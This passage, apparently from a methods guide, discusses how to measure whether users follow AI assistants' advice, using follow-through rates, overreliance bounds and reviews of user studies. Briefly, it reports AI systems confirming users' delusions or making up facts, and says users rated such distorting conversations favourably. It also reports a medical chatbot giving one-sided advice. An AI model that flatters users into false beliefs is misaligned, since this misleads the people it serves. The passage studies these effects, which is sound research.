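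Liu and Yu tracked the eye movements of 24 Chinese students as they revised essays with another system, Write & Improve, and found that the students often followed advice they doubted. The students took up 94% of the accurate corrections and 81% of the inaccurate ones. When the system flagged a word without offering a correction, it was wrong 45% of the time, and students still acted on 64% of the wrong flags. For instance, it flagged a correct use of "according to". Students told the researchers that no teacher had ever marked this as a mistake, yet all but two changed the phrase, and none of the changes improved the text.

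Liu and Yu conclude from their statistical tests that the feedback's accuracy had no impact on how students engaged with it. That conclusion is too strong, because a study with 24 students and only 25 inaccurate corrections could easily have missed a real difference.

Ranalli (2021), in *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing*, watched six Mandarin-speaking university students go through Grammarly's suggestions on their own coursework. The students' trust in the feedback shaped how they engaged with it, whereas earlier studies had pointed to learners' level of English. They also treated the task as proofreading rather than learning, perhaps because most suggestions came with the correction supplied. Someone who uses a tool that way may well assume that a sentence without a flag is finished. Uptake figures can't test this because they count only responses to flags.

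Language models make checking harder because their mistakes come in fluent explanations. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) gave people learning statistics a chatbot with planted errors, along with a textbook and access to search engines. According to the university's press release, Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they earned a small bonus for it. They got 25–30% of the practice problems right when the chatbot made errors, compared with 60–66% for people whose chatbot made none. Some saw no need to check an answer unless it conflicted with what they already knew, which is an unreliable test for beginners. People who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

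Other research finds that students struggle to judge what a model tells them. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), some programming students accepted ChatGPT's incorrect account of faults in their code. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) distinguishes mistakes students can easily spot, such as rejecting "0.30 euro" when the answer is 30 cents, from misleading explanations of a concept.

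Errors that people notice may do less damage. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 people to receive mathematics feedback that was never wrong, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to receive no feedback. People whose feedback was always wrong learned more than those who got none. They were also more confused and spent longer on the problems, and the researchers suggest that they noticed the errors and thought harder. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no statistically significant gain. Being wrongly told that an answer is correct doesn't prompt the same extra thought, so it would be unwise to expect the same benefit from it.

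### Logging approvals and checks

The basic fix is to record each approval as advice and count leaving the text unchanged as following it. This is easy when the assistant works through a fixed list, like PyrEval's six ideas. With an open request such as "check my claim", the researcher has to choose the units in advance, for example one line of the claim. Researchers should code an explicit "line 7 is fine" separately from silence about line 7, because a user may not read silence as approval. They should count silence as advice only if the user asked for the whole document to be checked.

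Approvals also need their own follow-through rate. There are usually many of them, and people leave most of their work alone anyway, so counting them with suggestions raises the combined rate, as it did from 40% to 85% for the expense claim. Whoever compiles the answer key also needs to check a random sample of approved lines, because checking only the lines with suggestions would miss every wrong approval.

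When a user leaves an approved line alone, it is unclear whether they checked it, as with an untouched verdict in FeedbackWriter, so the log should record evidence of checking. For the expense claim, it should record whether the user opened the receipt for an approved line. Time on the page is weaker evidence, and Li and Hsu's students show that people can read the relevant material and still miss the mistake. The log needs separate codes for lines the user changed, lines left alone after a visible check, and lines left alone without one. The last two should be separated because someone who checked and still missed a mistake may need better information, while someone who never looked may only need a reason to look.

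Asking people whether they checked would fill some gaps. As with ratings, it's safer to ask only a small random sample, because the question can change what people do. The students who had to explain themselves to an interviewer spent much longer on the feedback than those who worked alone.

None of this shows what the approval itself caused. The strict definition of overreliance doesn't help, because it counts only people who gave up a right answer, and work that receives a wrong approval was already wrong. It therefore excludes every wrong approval, even one that stopped someone from rereading a line and finding the mistake.

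The random comparison used for suggestions can be adapted to measure this. The assistant assesses every line but shows only a random half of its approvals and displays "no verdict" in place of the rest. Suppose people correct 30% of the mistakes in lines marked "no verdict" and 20% of the mistakes in lines shown as approved. Showing the approvals then lowers the correction rate by ten percentage points. This difference may slightly overstate the harm if "no verdict" makes people more careful than they would be without an assistant.

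Li, Hsu and colleagues also suggest making approvals more detailed. Instead of just marking an answer correct, the grader would show which words satisfied which requirement. A student could then see if the grader had misinterpreted those words. The researchers haven't tested this, but it would also help with measurement, because a user could check each stated reason and an auditor could mark it right or wrong.

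### Weighing the two errors

Wrong approvals and false alarms rarely cost the same, so adding them together can mislead. A simple total weights each by its consequences:

cost of following wrong advice = (wrong approvals followed × cost of a missed mistake) + (false alarms followed × cost of a needless change)

In Dey and colleagues' data, students followed 52 wrong approvals and 22 false alarms. Suppose that leaving out a scientific idea is five times as bad as rewriting one already there. The weighted total is then 52 × 5 + 22 × 1 = 282, and the edits students made after false alarms account for only 22, or 8%. The weights are a judgement about the task. If an assistant wrongly questions a correct drug dose, changing the dose could be far worse than missing a typing error elsewhere in the notes.

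The weights matter for design because a system that gives fewer wrong approvals will usually raise more false alarms. For homework, Li, Hsu and colleagues recommend reducing wrong approvals. When students got the altered problem wrong after a false alarm, 22 of their 23 answers still showed that they understood the code, and most had just reworded a good answer badly. After a wrong approval, they often repeated the original mistake.

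The course's instructors had made the opposite choice, apparently because students complained about right answers marked wrong. (The paper's sentence names the other error, which looks like a slip.) Companies that rely on thumbs-down ratings could make the same choice for the same reason, since users won't complain about wrong approvals they don't notice. But reducing wrong approvals no matter how many false alarms result would also be a mistake, because frequent false alarms may lead people to ignore the tool's correct warnings, as Bai and Hu's students may have done.

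## Measure follow-through when the action happens outside the log

When someone asks for help with an essay or an expense claim, the log can hold both the advice and the revised text. But much other advice is about actions the log doesn't record. Suppose a man asks an assistant how to sleep better. It suggests giving up coffee after lunch, charging his phone outside the bedroom, and seeing his doctor if he still sleeps badly in a month. The log ends when he closes the window, before he has done any of this.

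A researcher could ask him later, look for clues in his later messages, or match the conversation to records that someone else keeps. Each source leaves out different people:

| Evidence | Example | Who is missing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later self-report | He says in a survey that he gave up afternoon coffee | People who don't answer the survey | People misremember, or give the answer they think is wanted |
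| Later messages | He comes back and mentions that his phone now stays in the kitchen | People who never return, or who start a new conversation | Users mention only what they choose to |
| Linked records | The surgery has an appointment in his name | People whom nobody can match, and anyone who acts where no record exists | A record of an action doesn't show the reason for it |

### The UK advice trial

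Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) relied on self-report to measure follow-through in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 people who broadly matched the UK population, and each person talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight covered every combination of three choices about the model's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, practical advice, and whether they included personal information about the participant. The control group talked about a hobby or interest.

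Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the advice. In the eight personal-advice conditions, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% in the control group. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to eight percentage points. The other two choices made no clear difference.

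Dropout can't have changed the result much. If none of the missing 5% followed the advice, the overall rate would be about 72%, and if all did, it would be about 77%. But everyone in the trial came from a paid online panel and talked to the model because it was part of the study, so people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis may behave differently.

The 75.6% is also a share of people, so someone who tried one suggestion out of ten counts the same as someone who tried all ten. The paper reports rates of 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below 75.6% even though these topics made up most of the conversations, so the overall and topic rates probably use different denominators.

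The control group's result shows why self-reports are hard to interpret. Nearly six in ten people said they had followed advice from a chat about a hobby, though the model had not been instructed to give any. Many were probably telling the truth, since the model still offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and a keen baker might well try a recipe it suggested. Others may have misremembered, or said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge both risks, but the trial could not separate true reports from false ones.

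The 16-point gap between 75.6% and 59.5% shows how much more often people report following advice after discussing a personal problem than after discussing a hobby. It doesn't mean that only 16% of people really followed the advice, because that would treat every yes from the hobby group as false. It also doesn't show how many people would have acted anyway, because the hobby group had different problems and got different suggestions.

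People were more likely to report later that they had followed the advice if they had said straight after the conversation that they intended to, or if they had found the advice surprising. Their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable it was did not predict following, which fits the weak links between ratings and action in most of the education studies. However, the statistical model included intention alongside all the ratings. If people intend to follow advice because they find it valuable, the value rating may add nothing to that model even if it would predict following by itself. Intention may also predict the report better than it predicts the action, since someone who has said she will do something may feel bound to say that she did.

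The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the control. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who reported following the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell whether both kinds of conversation helped equally or neither helped.

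### Whether people adjusted to the stakes

Luettgau and colleagues also conclude that users didn't adjust their reliance to the stakes. To measure stakes, they had GPT-4o pick the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rate how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo, and how long it would take. They combined the three ratings into one score. Users reported following advice at similar rates across the scale, and the rate was above 60% even in the highest categories.

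The conclusion doesn't follow from these rates, mainly because the trial contained almost no advice known to be bad. A filter checked every message for harmful advice and replaced any it flagged before the participant saw it. The researchers later judged 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one. If nearly all the advice was sound, following it just as often when the stakes were high may have been right.

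People could also have been more careful with high-stakes advice without following it less often. Suppose an AI suggests that one person drink herbal tea in the evening and that another ask for a lower dose of a medicine. The first person tries the tea, while the second reads the leaflet and rings a pharmacist before asking for the lower dose. Both followed the advice, and only a record of the checking would show that the second person took more care because the stakes were higher.

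The stakes score describes one piece of advice, while the question about following advice covered the whole conversation. Someone advised to leave her job and update her CV might have only updated her CV and still said yes. The estimate also leaned towards less following at higher stakes, and its plausible range only just included zero, so people may have adjusted modestly to the stakes. The researchers also report that most people raised fairly low-stakes issues.

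This also doesn't show that people relied on the model correctly, because harmless advice can still be useless or wrong for the person who gets it. The experts whose judgements trained the filter often disagreed (kappas of 0.11 to 0.35), and the researchers reviewed only flagged messages, so they couldn't find harmful ones the filter had missed.

Luettgau and colleagues still have reason to worry that a worse model could do a lot of damage if people act on serious advice this readily and can't tell when it is bad. Testing this would require giving people wrong advice at several levels of stakes, which would be unethical when the advice is about their own marriages or medicines. Fictional cases would be safer, but people may be less careful when nothing real depends on the answer.

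### Stated intentions over five days

Asking people on the same day reduces memory errors but gives them little chance to act first. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who discussed their relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. In one group, the model had no information from earlier sessions. In another, it received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and in a third, it received a profile based on a survey the person had filled in beforehand.

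After each session, people rated their agreement with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" on a seven-point scale. The paper calls this "advice uptake", but it is a stated intention. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone later acted on the advice.

After the first day, both personalised groups scored lower than the group without personalisation, by 0.34 points for the memory group and 0.39 for the survey profile group. Scores then rose in all three groups, fastest in the survey profile group, which closed about half of its gap by the fifth day.

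Akbulut and colleagues give the more plausible explanation for the memory group's low score in a footnote. Both personalised models had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, and these may have changed the advice itself. They also suggest that people may at first dislike advice from a model that seems to know them, but that can't explain the memory group's score, because its model had nothing to remember on the first day.

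In the UK trial, however, personal information made people slightly more likely to report following the advice. The results don't necessarily conflict, because one study asked about intentions on the day and the other about actions weeks later, and the models had different instructions.

The rising scores come only from the 999 people who finished all five sessions, out of the 1,107 who finished the first. The paper doesn't report results for the others, so anyone who left because the advice was useless is missing from every day's average.

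The study also included one action that the researchers could observe. After the last session, people listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, with a promised bonus for valid ones. They could copy ideas from an AI assistant that offered ten plausible uses and ten that the researchers considered impossible. Neither kind of personalisation clearly changed how many impossible ideas people copied. The memory group copied about 0.5 more plausible ideas than the group without personalisation (p = .027, uncorrected for multiple tests).

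The answer key for this task looks wrong in places. It lists replacing a compass needle and picking a deadbolt lock as "impossible" uses of a paperclip, but a magnetised steel paperclip does work as a compass needle, and people do pick locks with paperclips. The study may therefore have counted some good judgement as overreliance. Whether people copy ideas about paperclips may also be weak evidence of how they treat advice on their relationships.

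### What users say when they come back

People sometimes return to a conversation and say how things went. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such remarks in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from about a week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant leads people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values, which is a narrower subject than following advice.

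To protect privacy, language models did the reading. A small model first set aside conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential harm:

- **Reality distortion**, such as confirming a user's delusion or making up facts.
- **Value judgement distortion**, where the user hands moral judgements over to the assistant.
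- **Action distortion**, where the user hands over personal decisions, for example by asking for the exact words of a message to a partner.

These ratings measure only the potential for harm. Someone who asks for a word-for-word break-up message may never send it, or may send it and be glad. So when the rating was moderate or severe, Sharma and colleagues also used the model to check for signs of "actualized" harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. In one group of conversations, people sent messages the assistant had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

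Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for value judgement or action distortion was rarer. The model flagged actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and actualized action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). It flagged no actualized value judgement distortion.

These figures are not follow-through rates, because they leave out everyone who acted on the assistant's advice and was happy with the result, and the denominator includes conversations that contained no personal advice (about 40% concerned software development). The reality figure also includes people who came to believe something false, whether or not they acted on it.

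Sharma and colleagues consider the actualized figures a likely lower bound. People may act on bad advice without realising it was bad, or regret it and never tell the assistant. They may also tell it in a new conversation, and the researchers could only examine each conversation in isolation. The first model also wrongly excluded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

All of these would make the true rates higher than the reported ones, but false alarms would make them lower. Only 18 in every 100,000 conversations showed actualized action distortion. If the model wrongly flagged just one conversation in 10,000, false alarms would make up more than half of those 18. The researchers report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but that isn't precise enough to rule out such an error rate, and they warn against treating their rates as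 exact. The true rates are probably higher than reported, but they could be lower.

The paper also compares these signs with helpfulness ratings, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations where the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where the signs concerned actions or value judgements.

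This makes sense, because a user who believes a false story thinks the assistant helped, while a user who regrets a message knows it didn't. But the low ratings are partly a result of how the cases were selected, since the model often identified them by the user's regret. A company that searched only its thumbs-down conversations for overreliance would miss many users who hadn't noticed their mistake.

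Potential for harm became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from changes in who leaves ratings.

### Matching conversations to records

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used hospital records rather than self-reports to measure what people did. In June 2025, they ran an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, where some patients who booked online were randomly chosen to receive a link to a medical chatbot before their visit. The researchers then used patient identifiers to match the chatbot's logs to the hospital's records of prescriptions and tests.

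The chatbot's advice was heavily one-sided. It attached a caution to about 70% of its mentions of general medication and around 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time.

Treatment changed in the same direction. Patients with the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription (the average was 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (the average was 23%). Because the link was assigned at random, patients' existing plans are unlikely to explain these differences, whereas they remained a possible explanation in the UK trial.

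Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had the link, or 17.1%. If the link made no difference to anyone who ignored it, the whole effect came from those visits:

effect of using the chatbot = effect of offering it / share who used it

For prescriptions that is 4.6/0.171, or about 27 percentage points, and for tests it is about 16.

Even so, the study doesn't give a follow-through rate. It compares averages, so it can't show whether a particular patient followed the chatbot's advice. The doctor also makes the final decision about a prescription. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' own knowledge, which suggests that patients mentioned the advice to their doctors, but the records don't include what patients said. The records also don't show whether the missing prescriptions were unnecessary, and Chen and colleagues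 don't claim to know whether patients were better off overall.

Linked records also leave some people out. About a third of the hospital's outpatients walked in without booking online, so they were never in the experiment. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments, and the researchers couldn't match the conversations for 42 of the 998 visits. Patients with the link were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but some may have gone to another hospital, which these records wouldn't show.

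The researchers also surveyed patients. Those who had the link said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, and doctors also thought these patients were less compliant. But the records showed no material change in whether patients attended appointments, bought their medicines or completed their tests. The abstract's claim that AI access reduced compliance therefore rests on opinions and intentions. The records are better evidence of what patients did, although they can't show whether anyone took the medicine at home.

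Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the rate was lower, about 11%, among those with the link. If 75% of respondents said they had followed some advice, the true share among all patients could still be anywhere from about 10% to 97%, depending on what those who didn't answer had done.

### A follow-up protocol

A company could combine the strengths of these studies in a small trial. The suggestion to charge a phone outside the bedroom is a good one to test, because withholding that suggestion from some users does little harm.

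1. **Create a control group.** Ask users for permission to contact them later, then show the suggestion to a random half of those who ask about sleep. The other half get the rest of the advice as usual.
2. **Choose the date in advance.** Three weeks is enough for moving a phone charger. The suggestion to see a doctor after a month needs a later follow-up, and it should count only for people who are still sleeping badly.
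3. **Ask about the action before mentioning the advice.** "On how many of the last seven nights did you charge your phone outside your bedroom?" is harder to answer from a general wish to please than "Did you follow the advice?" Both groups should get the same question.
4. **Then ask about the advice.** List the suggestions and let people say whether they followed each one fully or partly, decided against it, or couldn't do it. Include one that the assistant never made. The share who claim to have followed it gives a rough idea of how many false reports to expect.
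5. **Ask for corroboration.** Request a simple piece of evidence from a random sample of those who say they acted, such as a screenshot of the phone's overnight activity. It can't prove where the phone was, but it can contradict a false claim. People should be free to refuse, and should get the same payment whatever they answer.
6. **Pursue the people who don't reply.** Try a random sample of them again by another route, and report how the result would change if all or none of the missing people had acted.

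Suppose 45% of people who saw the suggestion say they charged their phone outside the bedroom on most nights, compared with 20% of people who didn't see it. The apparent effect is 25 percentage points. When asked for evidence, 80% of those who said yes in the first group can supply it, and 90% in the second:

| | Saw the suggestion | Didn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Say they did it | 45% | 20% |
| Can support the claim | 36% | 18% |

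People who said they acted but sent no screenshot may be telling the truth, so the true rates could be anywhere between the two rows. The effect is smallest if every unsupported claim is false in the first group and true in the second (36 − 20 = 16 points), and largest if the reverse holds (45 − 18 = 27 points). This range assumes that the evidence is genuine, that people who said no were telling the truth, and that everyone replied. If 10% of each group didn't reply, the range could widen by up to about ten points in either direction, so it may be worth spending more on reaching those people than on collecting screenshots.

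## Work out what a follow-through rate shows without an answer key

Even a perfect record of what people did doesn't show which advice was right. Suppose a company has solved every problem of logging and follow-up, and knows that its users followed 84% of the assistant's advice. That figure mixes two rates, one for correct advice and one for wrong advice:

F = aC + (1 − a)W

The follow-through rate is F = aC + (1 − a)W, where a is the share of advice that is correct, C is the share of correct advice that people follow, and W is the share of wrong advice that they follow, or the loose overreliance rate. The equation holds because every piece of advice that someone follows is either correct or wrong. For the bookkeeper who checked 100 expenses, a was 0.80, C was 71/80 and W was 13/20, so F was 0.71 + 0.13 = 0.84.

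One observed number can't determine three unknowns. As with the expense claim, the same rate could come from a user who gets every decision right (if a is 0.84) or one who gets every decision wrong (if a is 0.16). The UK trial's figure, that 75.6% of people said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, is ambiguous in the same way.

### Limits on following wrong advice

Suppose the company learns a from separate testing, for example by asking experts to mark the assistant's answers to similar questions. (If the experts can mark the advice in the log itself, they have an answer key for those pieces and can count W directly.) Rearranging the equation gives:

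W = (F − aC) / (1 − a)

C is still unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. W is lowest if people followed all the correct advice (C = 1) and highest if they followed none of it (C = 0):

lowest possible W = (F − a) / (1 − a), or 0 if that is negative

highest possible W = F / (1 − a), or 1 if that is greater than 1

For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, three follow-through rates give very different results:

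| F | (F − a) / (1 − a) | F / (1 − a) | Possible values of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −1.5 | 7.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.96 | 0.60 | 9.6 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 0.05 | −8.5 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |

If 100 pieces of advice include ten errors, people who follow 96 pieces decline only four, so they can't have caught more than four errors. People who follow five can't have followed more than five errors. But people who follow 75 decline 25, which could include all ten errors or none.

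In general, if a is above one half and F lies between 1 − a and a, the first formula gives zero or less and the second gives one or more, so W can be anything from 0 to 1. This happens at every follow-through rate from 10% to 90% when a = 0.90, and from 1% to 99% when a = 0.99. The follow-through rate therefore usually reveals less about overreliance when the assistant is better.

The same log is more informative about correct advice, because there is more of it. If people followed 75 pieces of advice, between 65 and 75 of those were among the 90 correct ones, so people declined between 17% and 28% of the correct advice. The company can therefore make a fair estimate of underreliance, but it can't estimate overreliance from this log.

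*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives equivalent limits for the share of final decisions that are right. In its example, an AI is right about seven out of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows its advice on seven. The person gets 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the decisions right, depending on which seven pieces of advice they follow.

They also suggest thinking of F above a as overreliance and F below a as underreliance. This reasonably describes how much people follow advice, but it could mislead a company that wants to know about errors. With F at 75% and a at 90%, its users would count as underreliant even if they had followed every piece of wrong advice.

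The limits also depend on measuring the assistant's accuracy correctly. If F is 0.96, the lowest possible W is 43% when the true accuracy is 93%, and 69% when the true accuracy is 87%. A benchmark score is adequate only if the benchmark resembles what users ask, and the company should report the limits for a range of plausible accuracies.

### Narrowing the limits

Political scientists have long worked on this problem because the secret ballot hides how each person votes. They may know what share of a precinct's residents are black and what share of all residents voted, but not how many black residents voted. They call inferring individual behaviour from such totals "ecological inference". King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, starts from the same equation, with turnout in place of F and the two groups of residents in place of correct and wrong advice. He credits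 the method of limits to Duncan and Davis (1953).

King points out that researchers can often narrow the limits by calculating them for small areas and adding up the results. In one Pennsylvania state senate district, the district totals alone were consistent with any Hispanic turnout from 0% to 100%. Calculating limits separately for its 250 precincts narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 43.7%.

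A company can do the same with kinds of advice. Suppose an assistant gives 200 pieces, half about tax rules and half about wording, and testers have measured its accuracy on each:

| Kind of advice | Correct | Wrong | Followed | Wrong pieces followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rules | 82 | 18 | 94 | 12 to 18 |
| Wording | 98 | 2 | 56 | 0 to 2 |
| **Total** | **180** | **20** | **150** | **12 to 20** |

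The totals give a = 0.90 and F = 0.75, which are consistent with any value of W. But users declined only six pieces of tax advice, so they must have followed at least 12 of the 18 wrong ones. W is therefore at least 12/20, or 60%. Splitting the advice by type helps here because users followed nearly all the tax advice. If both types had follow-through rates in the uninformative range, splitting would not have narrowed the possible values of W.

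An assumption about which of C and W is higher can also help. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) develops this approach for data on groups and neighbourhoods. If people follow correct advice at least as often as wrong advice, W can't be higher than F, because F is a weighted average of C and W. With F at 75%, W is at most 75%. The assumption is usually reasonable, but it may not hold for the students with the roller-coaster essays, who acted on wrong "missing" marks more often than on correct ones.

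Guessing the middle of the range is riskier. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) predicted that the share of right decisions would fall near the middle of its possible range. In their pilot, 121 people decided whether to make loans, with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. The middle of the range was 66.7%, and the three groups got between 65.5% and 66.9% of decisions right.

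Guessing the middle of the range is less accurate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People with the richest interface followed 74.1% of the advice, so their share of right decisions could have been anywhere from 49.1% to 99.1%. The middle of that range is 74.1%, but only 66.9% of their decisions were right. For W, the middle of the range is 50% with every interface, but the true figure rose from 56.2% with the plainest interface to 64.6% with the richest.

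### Changes after a model update

Companies may be more interested in whether the follow-through rate is rising than in its level. Suppose it goes from 72% to 76% after a model update. The assistant may be giving better advice, its users may have become more credulous, or both. All four explanations below fit the new rate exactly:

| | a | C | W | F | Wrong pieces followed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
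| **Before the update** | 80% | 80% | 40% | 72% | 8 |
| Better advice, same behaviour | 90% | 80% | 40% | 76% | 4 |
| Same advice, more credulous users | 80% | 80% | 60% | 76% | 12 |
| Better advice, slightly more credulous users | 85% | 82% | 42% | 76% | about 6 |
| Worse advice, more credulous users | 70% | 82% | 62% | 76% | about 19 |

Users follow half as many wrong pieces of advice in the first explanation and more than twice as many in the last, but a dashboard with only F would show the same four-point improvement in both cases.

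Testing both versions of the model narrows the possibilities. If C and W stay the same, F changes by the change in accuracy multiplied by C − W. In the first explanation, that is 0.10 × 0.40, or four points. Since C − W can't be greater than 1, F can't rise by more than accuracy does unless C or W changes. So if accuracy rose by two points and F rose by four, people's behaviour must have changed too, once testers have allowed for any change in what users ask about. But if accuracy rose by ten points, a four-point rise in F is consistent with unchanged behaviour and with several kinds of change.

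Better advice may make people less careful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research by Dunning and others in which people tended to overrely on highly skilled AI agents and underrely on less skilled ones. The number of errors that get through can still fall. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while W rises from 40% to 60%, people follow six pieces of wrong advice per 100 instead of eight, even though they catch a smaller share of the errors.

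### Comparing two tasks

Using two tasks instead of one can give an exact answer, at the price of a strong assumption. Suppose the same people use an assistant to check spelling, where it is right 95% of the time and they follow 80% of its advice. They also use it to check contracts, where it is right 70% of the time and they follow 70%. If C and W are the same for both tasks, there are two equations and two unknowns:

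0.95C + 0.05W = 0.80

0.70C + 0.30W = 0.70

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.25C − 0.25W = 0.10, so C is 0.40 higher than W. Substituting that into either equation gives C = 0.82 and W = 0.42. The company would conclude that its users follow 82% of correct advice and 42% of wrong advice, without checking any of the advice in the log.

This is a two-task version of Goodman's 1953 method, which fits a line through data from many areas. Zax (2018) notes in *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* that if each rate is the same in every area, two areas determine both rates exactly. But with only two tasks, no data are left to test whether each rate is the same in both.

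Here, they probably aren't. Most people can spot a misspelt word, but a wrong contract clause may look fine to anyone but a lawyer. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks to stronger overreliance. People checking contracts might also follow more of the correct advice, because they feel less able to judge it. Or they might follow less of it, because mistakes in contracts are expensive. Fairly modest differences change the answer a lot:

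| How contracts differ from spelling | Spelling: C | Spelling: W | Contracts: C | Contracts: W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 82% | 42% | 82% | 42% |
| W is ten points higher | 83% | 31% | 83% | 41% |
| W is ten points higher and C five points higher | 83% | 17% | 88% | 27% |
| C is five points lower | 81% | 55% | 76% | 55% |
| People can't tell correct from wrong advice in either task | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

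Every row produces the observed follow-through rates of 80% and 70%. In the third row, people rely on the assistant more when the task is harder, which is plausible, and W for spelling is 17%, less than half the original estimate. C for spelling hardly changes, because nearly all the spelling advice is correct and so C largely determines F.

In the last row, which is the most worrying, people never notice an error and just follow more advice on the task where the assistant is more reliable. King describes a similar model, which Freedman and colleagues built in 1991 to criticise Goodman's method. In it, black and white residents of a precinct vote alike, and voting differs only from precinct to precinct.

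A third task may not settle the matter. If the assistant also checks emails and is right 85% of the time, the first and last rows both predict a follow-through rate of 76%. A straight-line relationship between accuracy and follow-through would fit both rows, but Zax argues that with enough areas, a curve could rule out an explanation like the last row.

The method sometimes gives an impossible answer. If people had followed 90% of the spelling advice and 60% of the contract advice, W would come out at −24%. King saw this happen in a 1994 federal court case in Ohio, where an expert witness using Goodman's method estimated that 109.63% of black voters in one district had chosen the Democrat. Researchers can tell that an impossible answer is wrong, so King is more concerned that people will believe a wrong answer that falls between 0% and 100%.

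Small errors in F matter too. In this example, W equals 3.8 × the contract rate − 2.8 × the spelling rate, so a contract rate of 73% instead of 70% would raise W from 42% to 53%. Even with 1,000 independent pieces of advice for each task, chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about 13 points either way. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) strongly recommends routine sensitivity analysis for this kind of inference. For the two-task method, that means publishing a table like the one above alongside the estimate.

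### What the rate can still support

The follow-through rate does show how exposed people are to the assistant's errors. However accurate the assistant is, users can't catch more errors than the number of pieces of advice they decline. If they decline four pieces in every 100, they catch at most four errors. If ten of the 100 are wrong, users follow at least six of those, and if a faulty update raises the number of errors to 20 and users still decline only four pieces, they follow at least 16. A company with a very high follow-through rate therefore knows that it can't count on its users as a safeguard, even if it has never measured W.

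A known accuracy also limits how much of the followed advice could have been wrong at ordinary follow-through rates. If a is 90% and F is 75%, people followed 75 of every 100 pieces of advice, and at most 10 of those were wrong, or about 13%. That may be acceptable for an assistant that suggests email subject lines, but it wouldn't be in a hospital.

Comparisons are also sound when a company shows the same advice to randomly assigned groups. The advice is then equally accurate for every group, so a difference in F too large to be chance must come from how people responded. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that acceptance rates include people who already agreed with the AI. But random assignment spreads those people about evenly across the groups.

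In the used-car experiment, people followed 64.9% of the advice with the plainest interface and 74.1% with the richest. Even without an answer key, these figures are good evidence that the richer interface made people follow the AI more. But they don't show whether people used the advice better. We need the answer key to see that C rose from 67.8% to 77.4% and that W rose too.

Jakubik and colleagues' pilot shows how a higher follow-through rate can leave decisions no better. Some people saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each loan decision. Their follow-through rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 80%, against 74% for people who saw only the recommendation. They followed more of the correct advice, but they also followed 70.9% of the wrong advice, against 62.0%, and the two groups got almost the same share of decisions right. (The difference in following wrong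 advice could be chance, with a p-value of 0.14.)

A change that lowers F can improve decisions as much as one that raises it. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half the advice of an AI that is right 70% of the time, without being able to tell when it is right. They get half their decisions right. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, while another makes them follow 90%, including all the wrong advice. Both explanations raise the share of right decisions to 60%.

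The comparison also depends on the groups getting the same advice. In a chat, a new interface may change what people ask, which can make the assistant's accuracy differ between the groups. The used-car experiment avoided this by generating all the advice before anyone took part. A company can do something similar by randomly choosing how to display the assistant's suggestions only after they have been generated.

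## Choose a substitute for the missing answer key

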